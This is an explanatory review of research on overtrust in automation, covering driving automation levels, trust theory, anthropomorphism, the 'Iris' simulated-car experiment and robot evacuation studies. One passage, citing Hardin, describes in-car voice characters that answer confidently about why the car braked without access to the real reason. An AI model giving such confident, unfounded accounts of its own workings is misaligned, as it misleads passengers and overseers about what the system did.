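# Overtrust in autonomous systems: why people yield control to machines they feel they have a relationship with

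## Trust, reliance and the sense that a machine has a mind

Overtrust in automation is trust that goes beyond what a system can do in the situation at hand. Researchers have described it among pilots and ships' crews, and it now concerns anyone whose car can steer itself. Suppose a woman is driving home on a motorway in a car that keeps its lane and its distance from the vehicle in front. According to the manual, she must still watch the road, but she hasn't had to correct the car in two months. One evening she answers a message, looks up, sees that all is well, and answers the next message without looking up. A road crew has moved the lanes a few kilometres ahead, and the car may not be able to follow them without her help.

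Even if nothing goes wrong that evening, she may have given the car more control than it can safely handle. Its spotless record may have persuaded her, or she may believe that it recognises roadworks when it does not. Or her attention may have drifted because she had nothing to do. Some psychologists would add that a car with a voice and a name can come to seem like a person, and that people yield control more readily to something that seems like one. It is hard to tell how much this last explanation accounts for, because the other causes are usually present too.

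### Who has to watch the road

The kind of automation in a car determines which tasks the driver can safely stop doing. The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the car does | Who watches the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns the driver or brakes in an emergency | The driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | The driver |
| 2 (partial automation) | Steers and controls its speed | The driver, at all times |
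| 3 (conditional automation) | Drives itself under set conditions | The system; the driver may look away but must take over when asked |
| 4 | Drives itself within a limited area or set of conditions | The system; nobody has to stand ready |
| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | The system |

The car in the example is at Level 2. Levels 2 and 3 can feel the same to the driver for an hour at a time because the wheel turns by itself in both. When something goes wrong, a Level 3 car prompts the driver to return to manual control, which is called a takeover. A Level 2 driver may get no prompt and have to notice the problem herself.

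### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or machine will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, call this the most widely adopted definition in their field. Reliance is what the person then does, such as leaving the steering to the car or glancing at the road every ten seconds instead of every two.

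How much people trust a system often differs from how much they rely on it. A driver may trust the system and still steer by hand because switching it on is a nuisance, and a tired driver may rely on a system she doubts. Lee and See describe trust as an attitude that is based on beliefs about the machine and shapes an intention, which leads to action unless workload, confidence in one's own skill or lack of time prevents it. A trust questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of how well someone monitors the machine. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) compared people who scored high and low on a scale of general readiness to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the high scorers caught 53.4% of its failures and the low scorers 18.7%.

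Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Capability changes from one stretch of road to the next, so the same level of trust can be well calibrated on one part of a journey and wrong on another. Suppose a car needs a correction once every 10,000 kilometres on open motorway, but once every 20 kilometres in work zones, with their cones and temporary markings. A driver who expects one correction every 10,000 kilometres has well-calibrated trust on the open motorway. If she keeps that expectation in a work zone two kilometres long, she puts the chance of having to step in at 1 in 5,000, when it is actually about 1 in 10, or about 500 times higher.

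A driver who relied on the car's overall record would still misjudge when to trust it. If one kilometre in every hundred runs through roadworks, then over 10,000 kilometres she will have to correct the car about once on the open road and five times in roadworks. Averaging over the whole distance, she would expect to correct it about once every 1,700 kilometres. That is about six times as often as she needs to on the open road, but only about one-eightieth as often as she needs to in roadworks. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call temporal specificity, meaning that it does not follow moment-to-moment changes in the car's capability.

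Walker and colleagues object to counting a driver's experience in hours or kilometres. They argue that someone who has watched the car hold its lane through a thousand wide motorway curves has seen one situation a thousand times. To illustrate how trust grows, they cite an on-road study by Beggiato and colleagues (2015), in which 15 people used adaptive cruise control, a system that keeps a set distance from the car ahead, for the first time. The participants read the relevant part of the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their reported trust rose steeply after the first drive, levelled off after the fifth and never fell much. They tended to forget limitations they had read about but never met on the road. A driver whose car performs well on a narrow range of roads can therefore grow more confident in the system while knowing less about its limits than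 when she first read the manual.

The standard terms for the behaviour, as opposed to the attitude, come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance, which includes using a system without proper monitoring or in situations it was not designed for. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, which they attribute mainly to false alarms. Lee and See give examples of both. In a case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. In a case of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

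Complacency is narrower than misuse. It means checking a system less because it has usually worked. Some authors use the word for overtrust in general, but reduced checking doesn't always reflect overtrust, since a person may check less out of boredom while knowing that the machine can fail. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem as one of the "ironies of automation": as automatic control improves, more depends on what the human does in the rare moments when it fails, yet the human brings less practice and alertness to those moments. Parasuraman and Riley list several factors that affect monitoring, including workload, the automation's reliability and consistency, and how visibly it displays its own state. All of these can affect an operator even if she doesn't sense a mind in the machine.

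Lee and See's theory does allow for a more personal kind of trust. They sort the grounds for trust into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Between people, the counterpart of purpose is benevolence, the sense that the other person means well, and trust based on someone's motives is less fragile than trust based on reliability alone. A lane-keeping system has no motives, but a driver who senses goodwill in it might still trust it in this less fragile way. She might then be no more careful after a failure, even when she should be. This would be a separate cause of overtrust, and it would depend on when and why people sense a mind in a machine.

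### Why people see minds in machines

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human characteristics to a nonhuman thing, above all a mind that can think and feel. In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed three factors to explain why this tendency varies so much, even in one person facing one object. The first is elicited agent knowledge. People know most about human beings, and they apply that knowledge to anything that brings it to mind, such as an object with eyes or a voice. The second, effectance motivation, is the wish to understand and control one's surroundings. The third, sociality motivation, is the wish for company, which should make lonely people more inclined to find a companion in an object.

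An article from Chicago Booth, the business school where Epley teaches, describes a driver who gives her car no thought when it starts but pats the dashboard and pleads with it when it won't. This illustrates effectance, which Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested in five studies. They found that people anthropomorphised a thing more when it seemed unpredictable or when they had more to gain from mastering it. Evidence on the desire for company includes a study in which people who scored as lonelier on a questionnaire attributed more human traits to Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels that rolls away from the sleeper. Because this correlation could have other explanations, the researchers also induced loneliness, using film clips among other methods. Participants then attributed more human traits to pets and other animals and believed more in ghosts and angels, but these follow-ups did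 not test gadgets.

The effectance result complicates any simple account of overtrust. If erratic behaviour prompts people to look for a mind, then a driver whose car never makes mistakes should become more complacent but have less reason to see a mind in it, unless the designers have given the car outward signs of one, as in experiments with a simulated car named Iris.

Those outward signs are separate from the perception of a mind. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, reserve "humanlikeness" for features that designers put in and "anthropomorphism" for what people read into the result. People may see no mind in a robot with a carefully modelled face, yet attribute intentions to a plain box that moves about. So an experimenter who adds a voice to a car has changed the design, but still has to measure whether anyone perceived a mind.

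A second line of research holds that people can behave socially toward a machine without believing it has a mind. From the early 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford ran experiments under the heading "computers are social actors". In the best known, published in 1994, a desktop computer taught students 20 facts about American culture, tested them, and then praised its own teaching. Some students rated the computer's performance on the same machine, and others on an identical machine in another room. The average rating was 5.6 out of 10 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, much as people are usually kinder to someone's face than behind their back. Participants in these experiments denied that a computer deserved such courtesy. Nass and his co-author Byron Reeves concluded that the response was automatic, because human brains evolved when only living things behaved socially,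 and that it would not fade with experience of computers.

That conclusion has not held up well. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment from the original scripts with 132 participants, compared with 20 in the original comparison. The average rating was 5.7 in both conditions. Heyselaar proposes that people respond socially to technology only while it is new to them. Her data fit that explanation, but they fit equally well with the possibility that the original study, with ten students per group, overestimated the effect. She also concedes that today's participants may have assumed the two machines shared their data and so been polite to both.

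*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) predicts that the finding will carry over to machines that talk, because chatbots are still new and give richer social cues than desktop computers did. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that the old experiments typically involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules, not with a system that remembers its user. The finding has a more basic limit as evidence about overtrust. Lee and See define trust as applying only where a person could be harmed, and a student who flatters a computer tutor risks nothing. Politeness to a machine shows that people can slip into social habits with it, but it is not evidence that they would stop watching the road.

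### A mind, a bond and a habit

Discussions of people and their machines often confuse perceiving a mind in a machine, feeling a relationship with it and being familiar with it. Perceiving a mind can take a second and involve no attachment. The marketing researcher Ann McGill, stuck in traffic with a pickup truck looming in her mirror, thought it looked angry, though she had no bond with it. A felt relationship is a sense of continuing connection, such as companionship, loyalty or being known. Familiarity is only the knowledge that comes with use, such as most people have of their washing machine.

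Researchers have trouble separating the effects of bonds and familiarity because both take time to grow. A driver who has spent three years with a car may have both, along with a long run of uneventful trips. But more exposure does not always deepen the bond. Heyselaar cites a study in which people talked with a chatbot over three weeks and rated the friendship lower on intimacy and likability with each conversation. Phillips and de Visser likewise expect that people who learn how robots work will read less into them.

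It is well documented that people can feel they have a relationship with quite simple machines. *My Roomba Is Rambo* (Sung, Guo and colleagues, 2007) studied owners of the Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner, and found that those who developed a sense of intimacy with it took more pleasure in cleaning. *Emotional Attachment To Roombas Suggests Humans Can Love Their ‘Bots* (Popular Science, 2010) reported that of 30 committed users in research at Georgia Tech, two-thirds had named the robot and half had given it a gender. Committed users are enthusiasts, so the shares among all owners are probably lower. In an August 2025 survey of about 4,200 robot users in four countries, by the trade body GFU and the consultancy Oliver Wyman, users regarded 28% of robot vacuums as something close to a family member.

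These figures describe names and feelings, not reliance. Robot vacuums are also a poor test of reliance, because trusting one too much risks little more than a dirty floor. The behaviour recorded in the Georgia Tech research hardly suggests that people were handing over the work, since some owners tidied up before switching the robot on, rearranged rooms for it and bought rugs that would not tangle it.

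In *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel about the robots they used every day. Many gave the machines names and genders. PBS's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* (2013) quotes Carpenter as saying that personnel were angry to lose a robot because it was an important tool, "but then they would add 'poor little guy'", or mention that they had held a funeral for it. According to The Christian Science Monitor, the same people reported no reluctance to send their robots into minefields. They also told Carpenter that their attachment did not affect their performance, according to the University of Washington's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*.

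Carpenter was less sure, and wondered whether attachment might compromise outcomes in the field. For example, it might lead an operator to hold back a robot that he ought to risk. That would be disuse, the opposite of the motorway driver's mistake. Her study relied on interviews, so it recorded what operators said about their decisions but did not measure how much they relied on the robots.

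## A simulated car with a name and a voice

The bomb-disposal personnel Carpenter interviewed had named their robots themselves, and those who already depended on a robot may have been the most likely to name it. An experimenter can avoid this problem by giving a machine a name for some participants but not others. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) did this with a self-driving car in a simulator. Later researchers on in-car assistants often cite their conclusion that people trust a car more when it seems to have a mind.

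General Motors gave a grant for the work, and in Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2* Epley explained that carmakers' main difficulty was getting people to use self-driving cars, more than building them. The researchers were concerned with this problem rather than with overtrust, and they expected humanlike features to help. They reasoned that people would put more trust in a car that seems able to think and to sense its surroundings, just as they would rather have a thoughtful doctor than a thoughtless one. By trust they meant trust in the car's competence. They did not ask whether people thought the car meant well, so the experiment does not test the sturdier trust in motives that Lee and See describe between people.

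### The drive and the crash

The researchers randomly assigned 100 people, with an average age of 26, to three groups. The first group drove an ordinary car. The second had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter followed a script to explain the car's features, suggest when to use them and describe what was about to happen. The third had the same self-driving car, but with a name, Iris, a female gender and a recorded human voice that delivered almost the same script at set points along the route.

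Because of the shared script, both self-driving groups heard roughly the same information. They differed in whether the guidance seemed to come from a person or from the car. Because Iris announced what lay ahead, it may have seemed better informed as well as more human.

After the self-driving groups had practised, everyone drove two courses of about six minutes each. Between courses, they answered questions on scales from 0 to 10. Four questions measured perceived mind: how smart the car was, and how well it could feel what was happening around it, anticipate what was about to happen and plan a route. Eight measured trust, including how much people would trust the car in heavy and light traffic and how willing they were to give up control to it. Four measured liking.

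Near the end of the second course, on a rural highway, another car pulled out and struck the right side of the participant's car. The researchers had made the collision virtually unavoidable, and only one person, who was driving the ordinary car, escaped it. They compared each participant's heart rate in the 20 seconds after the impact with a baseline from earlier in the session. Later, 42 students watched videos of the participants and rated how startled each one looked. The researchers assumed that people who trust a car stay calmer when something alarming happens in it, so they averaged the heart-rate and startle scores, reversed so that a higher number meant a calmer person, and called the result behavioural trust. After the crash, participants also rated how responsible the car, its designers and its manufacturer were, and what punishment would be fitting, including whether the car should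 be destroyed.

### What the name and voice changed

The table gives the averages that Waytz and colleagues report. Perceived mind is on the original scale from 0 to 10, and looking away is a share of driving time. The other scores are standardised, so zero is roughly the average of all participants and 1 is one standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals differ) above it. The last column compares the two self-driving cars using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.65 means that the average person in the Iris group saw more of a mind in the car than about 74% of people in the nameless-car group.

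| Measure | Ordinary car | Self-driving, no name | Self-driving, Iris | Iris compared with no name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived mind | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 | *d* = 0.65 |
| Overall trust | −0.52 | 0.09 | 0.41 | *d* = 0.48 |
| Self-reported trust | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 | not significant (*p* = .14) |
| "Behavioural trust" (heart rate and startle) | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 | *d* = 0.68 |
| Liking | −0.49 | 0.18 | 0.30 | not significant (*p* = .55) |
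| Blame for the car and its makers | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 | *d* = 0.44, less blame |
| Time looking away | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.7% | not significant |

The name and voice made the car seem more like something with a mind, and they raised overall trust, which averages the eight questionnaire answers with the heart-rate and startle scores. But on the questionnaire alone, the two self-driving cars did not differ significantly (*p* = .14). A gap at least that large would turn up about one time in seven if the name and voice had no effect. Heart rate and startle are only two of the ten measures, but by rough arithmetic from the published averages, they account for nearly half of the gap in overall trust. Epley told Behavioral Scientist that people tended to report the most trust in the car with a voice and a gender. That matches the averages, but reported trust differed reliably only between the self-driving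 cars and the ordinary one.

Participants did not like Iris significantly more than the nameless car. They answered after only a few minutes with the car, so companionship or loyalty had little time to develop. The experiment therefore provides evidence about how people respond when they perceive a mind in a machine, but almost no evidence about how they respond when they feel they have a relationship with it.

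It is also unclear whether calm after a crash is a sign of trust. People in the nameless self-driving car reported far more trust than people in the ordinary car (*d* = 0.98), yet they were no calmer after the collision. This may be because passengers notice a collision later than drivers do, which would make them jump however much they trusted the car. Heart rate and startle had a correlation of only 0.28. A familiar voice may also soothe people, as a human passenger's can, without changing how well they think the car drives.

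### Whether a perceived mind caused the trust

Waytz and colleagues also made the more specific claim that the features raised trust by making the car seem to have a mind, an indirect effect known as mediation. They estimated how much perceived mind rose from one condition to the next, and how much trust rose with perceived mind when the condition stayed the same. Multiplying the two estimates gives the part of the effect that runs through perceived mind. To see how far chance might have shifted the answer, they repeated the calculation on 20,000 random resamplings of their data, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.31 to 0.55. Because the interval excluded zero, they concluded that perceived mind mediated the effect on trust.

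The researchers numbered the conditions 0 for the ordinary car, 1 for the nameless self-driving car and 2 for Iris, and treated the steps as equal. When three groups are equally spaced and the same size, the slope of the best-fitting straight line depends only on the two end groups, so it can't show whether the name and voice made a difference. Perceived mind was 2.63 in the ordinary car and 7.30 in Iris, which gives a slope of about 2.3 points per step. If the name and voice had made no difference and people had given the nameless car 7.30 too, the slope would still be about 2.3.

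So the first half of the calculation cannot separate the effect of a name and a voice from the effect of automation, which was larger. The ability to steer and control speed added 3.2 points to perceived mind, while Iris's extra features added 1.4. To support the claim about humanlike features, the analysis would have to compare only the two self-driving cars.

The two sets of questions also overlap. Calling a car smart and good at anticipating events is close to calling it competent, and the researchers used "trust" to mean belief in the car's competence. Participants answered both sets in one sitting, so those who already trusted the car may have rated it as smart for that reason. Random assignment supports the conclusion that the name, gender and voice together changed how people saw the car and how they reacted to the crash, but it does not establish that seeing the car differently caused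 the different reactions.

### From trust to overtrust

Participants had no chance to trust the car too much, because it never made an error of its own. They never had to notice that it had misread a lane marking or decide whether to take back the wheel, and closer attention would not have prevented the crash. Those who stayed calm in Iris were right to trust the car during the session.

The measure closest to reliance was the time people spent looking away from the simulated road. It was about ten seconds in six minutes in both self-driving cars, Iris and the one without a name. But six minutes in a laboratory is too short for the boredom of a daily commute to set in, so the lack of a difference is weak evidence that a voice is harmless. People in the ordinary car hardly looked away at all, which suggests that automation made people slightly less attentive whether or not the car had a name.

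*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) points out that a person can be willing to hand over control but unable to take it back. Waytz and colleagues asked how willing people were to give up control, but did not test whether people knew the car's limits or could have taken over from it.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Self-Driving Cars More Human May Gain Drivers' Trust* presented the result as encouraging for carmakers worried that nobody will buy their self-driving cars. But the result is concerning if the car still needs supervision. A driver who relaxes because a voice sounds intelligent may be slower to step in when needed, even though the voice has not made the car any better at driving.

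In the position paper *The Agent Is Not Your Driver*, Hardin (2026) points out that the voice usually has little to do with the driving. In most designs, the character is a separate program that comments on the driving system while presenting itself as the car. If a passenger asks why the car braked, the character may answer confidently without access to the real reason. Hardin worries mainly about passengers who come to depend on such a character and then feel betrayed when they discover that it is separate from the driving system. People may also overtrust the car because they judge its driving by the quality of the conversation. Iris was an extreme case because its recordings played at predetermined times, so participants who credited the car with foresight were partly crediting the people who wrote the script.

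### Later experiments with names, faces and voices

Some later studies also found more trust in humanlike interfaces. In *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Vehicles through Intelligent User Interfaces*, Ruijten, Terken and Chandramouli (2018) compared a conversational interface with a graphical one. Trust ratings averaged 4.46 for the conversational interface and 3.70 for the graphical one, a gap of a little over half a standard deviation. Participants also rated the conversational interface as more intelligent, more humanlike and more likable. They may have trusted it because it seemed human, or because they had a better impression of it overall. These are all ratings, so they don't show whether anyone would have watched the road less.

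Changing a character's body has had less effect. In *Driving With Agents* (Cheng, Meng and colleagues, 2022), 116 people drove a simulated route of about four kilometres with a talking assistant. For some the assistant was only a head, and for others it had a body, arms and legs. It appeared either on a screen or as a physical figure on the dashboard. The fuller body did not raise trust overall, and there were no significant differences in driving performance. People trusted the full-bodied character less on the dashboard than on the screen, apparently because a physical figure made them feel less in control.

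A more humanlike body did raise trust among people who were unfamiliar with in-car information systems. That would fit Heyselaar's suggestion that social responses to a technology fade as it becomes familiar, although a result that appears only in a subgroup needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The participants also drove the car themselves, so the experiment measured how well they drove but not how willing they were to let the car drive. *AVID*, a master's thesis (Aremyr and Jönsson, 2017), used a test course instead of a simulator and found no significant difference in trust between three degrees of humanlikeness. It had ten participants, so it could easily have missed even a large difference.

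Single experiments of this size are unreliable, so a meta-analysis, which statistically pools many studies, is stronger evidence. *How Does the Anthropomorphism of Automated Vehicles Shape Human Trust?* combines 66 articles with 5,903 participants. On average, humanlike interfaces raised trust in automated vehicles by 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. If that figure were exact, the average person with a humanlike interface would trust the car more than about 52% of people with a plain one, where 50% would mean no difference.

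This average combines effects in opposite directions. Humanlike sound was associated with higher trust (0.30) and humanlike visual features with lower trust (−0.48). Iris had a voice but no face, so the pooled effect for sound is the closer comparison, but it is still smaller than the 0.48 that Waytz and colleagues found for overall trust. A voice may well have a modest effect that their experiment, with about 33 people in each group, overestimated.

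The evidence is more favourable for AI systems in general. Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, in *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust*, pooled 62 studies with 18,878 participants and found a moderate positive correlation between humanlike features and trust. The two meta-analyses need not conflict, because many uses of AI carry less risk than letting it drive, and people may want more than a pleasant manner from a machine when their lives depend on it. The correlation could also arise because people who already like a system rate it as both more human and more trustworthy. Both meta-analyses concern trust, not how closely people monitor a machine.

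*Too Much Is as Bad as Too Little* (2025) reports a result that fits less well with the idea that perceiving a mind raises trust. In an experiment with 84 people, an automated car's assistant called drivers by name, expressed emotions, did both or did neither. Drivers who got both were more likely to sense a mind capable of feeling than drivers who got only one, but they showed less behavioural trust than drivers who got only emotion. They also found the car less useful than drivers who got either feature alone, and were less inclined to use it than drivers who heard only their name.

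In this study, a stronger impression of a mind was associated with less trust. The researchers relate this to an "uncanny valley of mind", the idea that a machine becomes unsettling when its inner life seems too human. The kind of mind may matter too. Waytz and colleagues asked mostly about intelligence and foresight, and drivers might welcome a car that seems to anticipate the road but feel uneasy about one that seems to have moods. Neither explanation is secure, with about 21 people in each group. Still, people were no more willing to yield control to a car that knew their name and showed feelings, even though it came closer to offering a relationship than Iris did.

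### Blame after a crash

A driver who doesn't blame her car for a mistake has less reason to watch it more closely the next time. In the original experiment, another driver caused every crash, yet people blamed the nameless self-driving car and its makers much more than people in the ordinary car blamed theirs (*d* = 1.29). Iris drew less blame than the nameless car. Waytz and colleagues explain this by analogy with a human driver, saying that when someone hits a driver known to be competent, people readily see that the other driver was at fault.

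But Iris had not caused the crash, so there was no mistake to excuse. Waytz and colleagues stress that their prediction depends on the type of accident. If the car had been able to avoid the collision, they would have expected people to give a humanlike car more credit for avoiding it. They did not test a crash caused by the car, which is the case that matters most for overtrust.

In *Towards Anthropomorphising Autonomous Vehicles*, Wallbridge, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues used a more ambiguous accident. Participants watched an animated video in which a fully self-driving car follows a bus, starts to overtake when the bus stops, and cannot brake in time for a pedestrian who steps out. Depending on the version, the car was silent, described its actions in the third person, or spoke as "I" and "we". Half of the conditions also included a small humanoid robot that spoke the words or just sat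 in view.

In interim results from 147 of a planned 300 people, neither the speech style nor the robot had a significant effect on trust or blame, although the first-person car seemed warmer and caused less discomfort. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 269 participants for a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so the lighter blame for Iris could still be real. This study, too, relied only on ratings, and its participants had no control to hand over because they were watching a 100-second video.

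### What drivers do when the car needs them

Hardin writes that in-vehicle characters increase drivers' overreliance on automated features, citing a systematic review by Ban and Jeon, *In-Vehicle Virtual Agents* (2025). Ban and Jeon note that researchers differ in how they define humanlike characters, build them and assess their effects, which makes it risky to draw one general conclusion. Experiments that record drivers' behaviour as well as their opinions have more mixed results than Hardin's sentence suggests.

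*Conversational voice agents are preferred and lead to better driving performance* describes an experiment in which 24 young drivers took four trips in a simulated Level 3 car, one with each of four assistants. The assistant was either terse ("Red light ahead") or conversational ("We are waiting for the signal to turn green"), and it spoke either as a voice alone or through a small humanoid robot. The car reached its limits four times on each trip, because of roadworks, fog, a tunnel or a jaywalker, and the driver had 4.5 seconds to take over. The takeover requests were worded the same for every assistant. The researchers paused each trip twice and quizzed the drivers about the traffic situation.

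The conversational style did not change trust ratings, but drivers who heard it scored lower on the quiz. The researchers suggest that these drivers may have felt comfortable with the assistant and relied too much on it to tell them what they needed to know. Drivers gave the robot higher trust ratings and glanced at it often, but they scored better on the quiz than with a voice alone. In this study, higher trust ratings did not go with lower quiz scores.

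When the car signalled them to take over, the drivers with the conversational assistant responded just as quickly, in about 1.4 seconds, and then drove more smoothly, despite their weaker grasp of the traffic. They held a steadier position in the lane at roadworks and moved less sharply from side to side in the other emergencies. Their weaker grasp of the traffic may have come from the assistant's wording rather than from overreliance, because its message "We are entering a new road" gives drivers less information about the road than the other version, "Exit ahead". Level 3 drivers are also allowed to look away until the car signals them, so a low quiz score alone does not show that they misused the system.

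*Pairing in-vehicle intelligent agents with different levels of automation* (2024), which covers three simulator experiments with 73 people, also links conversational assistants to steadier steering at lower levels of automation. Drivers became more visually distracted as automation increased. The same happened on a small scale in the original simulator, where people looked away more once the car could drive itself, and did so equally with and without Iris.

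## Two robot experiments: following a robot that has failed, and checking a robot less each week

Nobody who drove Iris saw the car make a mistake. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues, reports an experiment at Georgia Tech in which half the participants watched a robot make mistakes and, a few minutes later, had to decide whether to follow it through a building where a smoke alarm was sounding. In a later study in Munich, a robot worked perfectly for three weeks and then broke down. Participants had little chance to form a bond with either robot, so these experiments can show how far people yield control without one.

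### A guide that had already gone wrong

The Georgia Tech robot had a red base on four wheels, a sign reading "Emergency Guide Robot", and two arms holding illuminated wands. Participants, most of them students, expected to follow it to a meeting room and take a reading test. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, they also knew the researchers were testing the robot's ability to guide people to a room. They didn't know that an emergency was coming, or that a hidden researcher was controlling the robot.

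The main experiment had 26 participants. According to *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, 13 people had a robot that went efficiently to the room and 13 had one that took a roundabout route. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes a robot that led people into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one.

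Once the participant was in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. The participant opened the door and saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit and pointing towards the back of the building. The exit that way had no sign and the participant had never seen it, while the door they had come in by was marked with an exit sign. All 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had just watched it lose its way.

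The researchers then tested 16 more people in three small follow-up conditions where the robot performed worse. In one, the robot stopped on the way to the meeting room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another, with five participants, the robot did not move. In the last, with six, it pointed to a dark room that had furniture in the way and no visible exit.

Everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, but some people in the follow-ups did not, although news reports often said that everyone did. In WUSF's interview *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?* (2016), Robinette said that 37 of all 42 people followed the robot, two stood beside it without heading for either exit, and three went to the front door. That means 11 of the 16 people in the follow-ups went where the robot pointed. The researchers could get people to refuse only by having the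 robot make errors during the emergency itself. Even then, most of the six people it directed to a dark room did not leave the way they had come in, but that majority may include people who stood still, so it doesn't show that most of them entered the room.

### Whether they believed in the fire

Participants said afterwards that they had trusted the robot. Wagner reports that few had noticed the exit sign and that their attention had been on the robot. Most were therefore not choosing between the robot and the sign, although they must have remembered the door they came in by. The way back to that door also led through the smoky hallway, which gave them a reason other than trust in the robot to try another route.

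Participants also gave the emergency low scores for realism, though their ratings of confusion did change noticeably. The low scores are a problem for the researchers' conclusion, because trust in Lee and See's sense requires that something could go wrong, and a person who thinks the smoke is staged sees no risk in following the robot. The researchers acknowledged that participants may not have believed the emergency, and that they may have followed the robot out of politeness, because students readily trust technology, or because they thought following it was part of the task.

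That last explanation is hard to dismiss, because the experimenters had introduced the robot and told people to follow it, so following it may have been a way of obeying them. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, ran a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter tells the participant to give electric shocks to someone behind a wall. In one condition, 36 of 40 people pressed every switch they were told to. Given that level of obedience, it is less surprising that all 26 people followed the robot to a back door. Robinette and colleagues also didn't include a group that met the smoke without a robot, or with a cardboard arrow in its place, so it's unclear how much the robot mattered.

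A study by Booth and colleagues (2017), which Wagner summarises, avoids the experimenter problem because its participants did not know they were in an experiment. A robot asked students to let it through a secure door shortly after they had received a security warning. When the robot had an excuse for entering, 80% opened the door. In 15 of the interviews afterwards, people said they had thought the robot might be carrying a bomb, and in 13 of those cases they had let it in anyway. However, they were doing the robot a favour rather than relying on its guidance.

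### Deference on a screen and in other tasks

In earlier online studies, the same researchers had found people much less forgiving of a robot's mistakes. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015) had people navigate simulated mazes against the clock, with an optional robot guide. After one poor performance, about half reported less trust in the robot, and the share was similar in a simulated emergency. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (2015), the team found that apologies and promises could win back the trust of people who had seen the robot make a mistake, depending on when the robot delivered them.

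*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a later virtual experiment that compared a robot that led people all the way to an exit with stationary robots that directed people from one to the next. Some participants also saw a crowd running in the opposite direction. The table shows the share of participants who followed the robot.

| What the participant had seen | Robot leads the way | Robots point the way |
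|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| An earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, a crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| An earlier mistake and a crowd | under 12% | 3% |

In the virtual building, barely a quarter of people went where the robot pointed, even when it had made no earlier mistake, but everyone did in the main physical experiment. Real smoke and a real alarm may have put people under pressure that a screen can't reproduce, though this explanation is weaker because the participants didn't find the emergency realistic. Among other differences, the physical experiment had staff in the building and no crowd to copy. The crowd in the virtual building discouraged people from following the robot more than the robot's own mistake did. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that people were more likely to follow a robot against a crowd if it explained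 itself, even when the explanation contained no useful information.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tried to find out whether people defer to a robot because they think it is competent or because they treat it as an authority. In their study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, 135 people saw eight images flash past, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile. The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, people reversed their answers 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%.

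Giving way to the robot could have been reasonable. When two equally accurate judges disagree about a yes-or-no question, each is equally likely to be right, and these participants were initially only about 55% confident. Their mistake was to assume that the robot could read the images, when their only evidence was its own statement that it was programmed to process imagery. People who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed their answers more often, which the researchers take as evidence that competence mattered and not just authority. But participants gave those ratings after the task, and some may have rated the robot highly because they had already deferred to it. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen, and a second experiment found only modestly more trust in the most humanlike version than in the least humanlike.

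People also defer to robots when nothing is urgent, though how much they defer seems to depend on what they think the machine is good at. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a home healthcare robot's information conflicted with a person's memory, and participants tended to side with the robot and assume that the person had forgotten. They may often be right to do so, since machines keep better records than people do. People were more skeptical of moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, participants questioned whether a robot adviser understood right and wrong, and none reported following it blindly.

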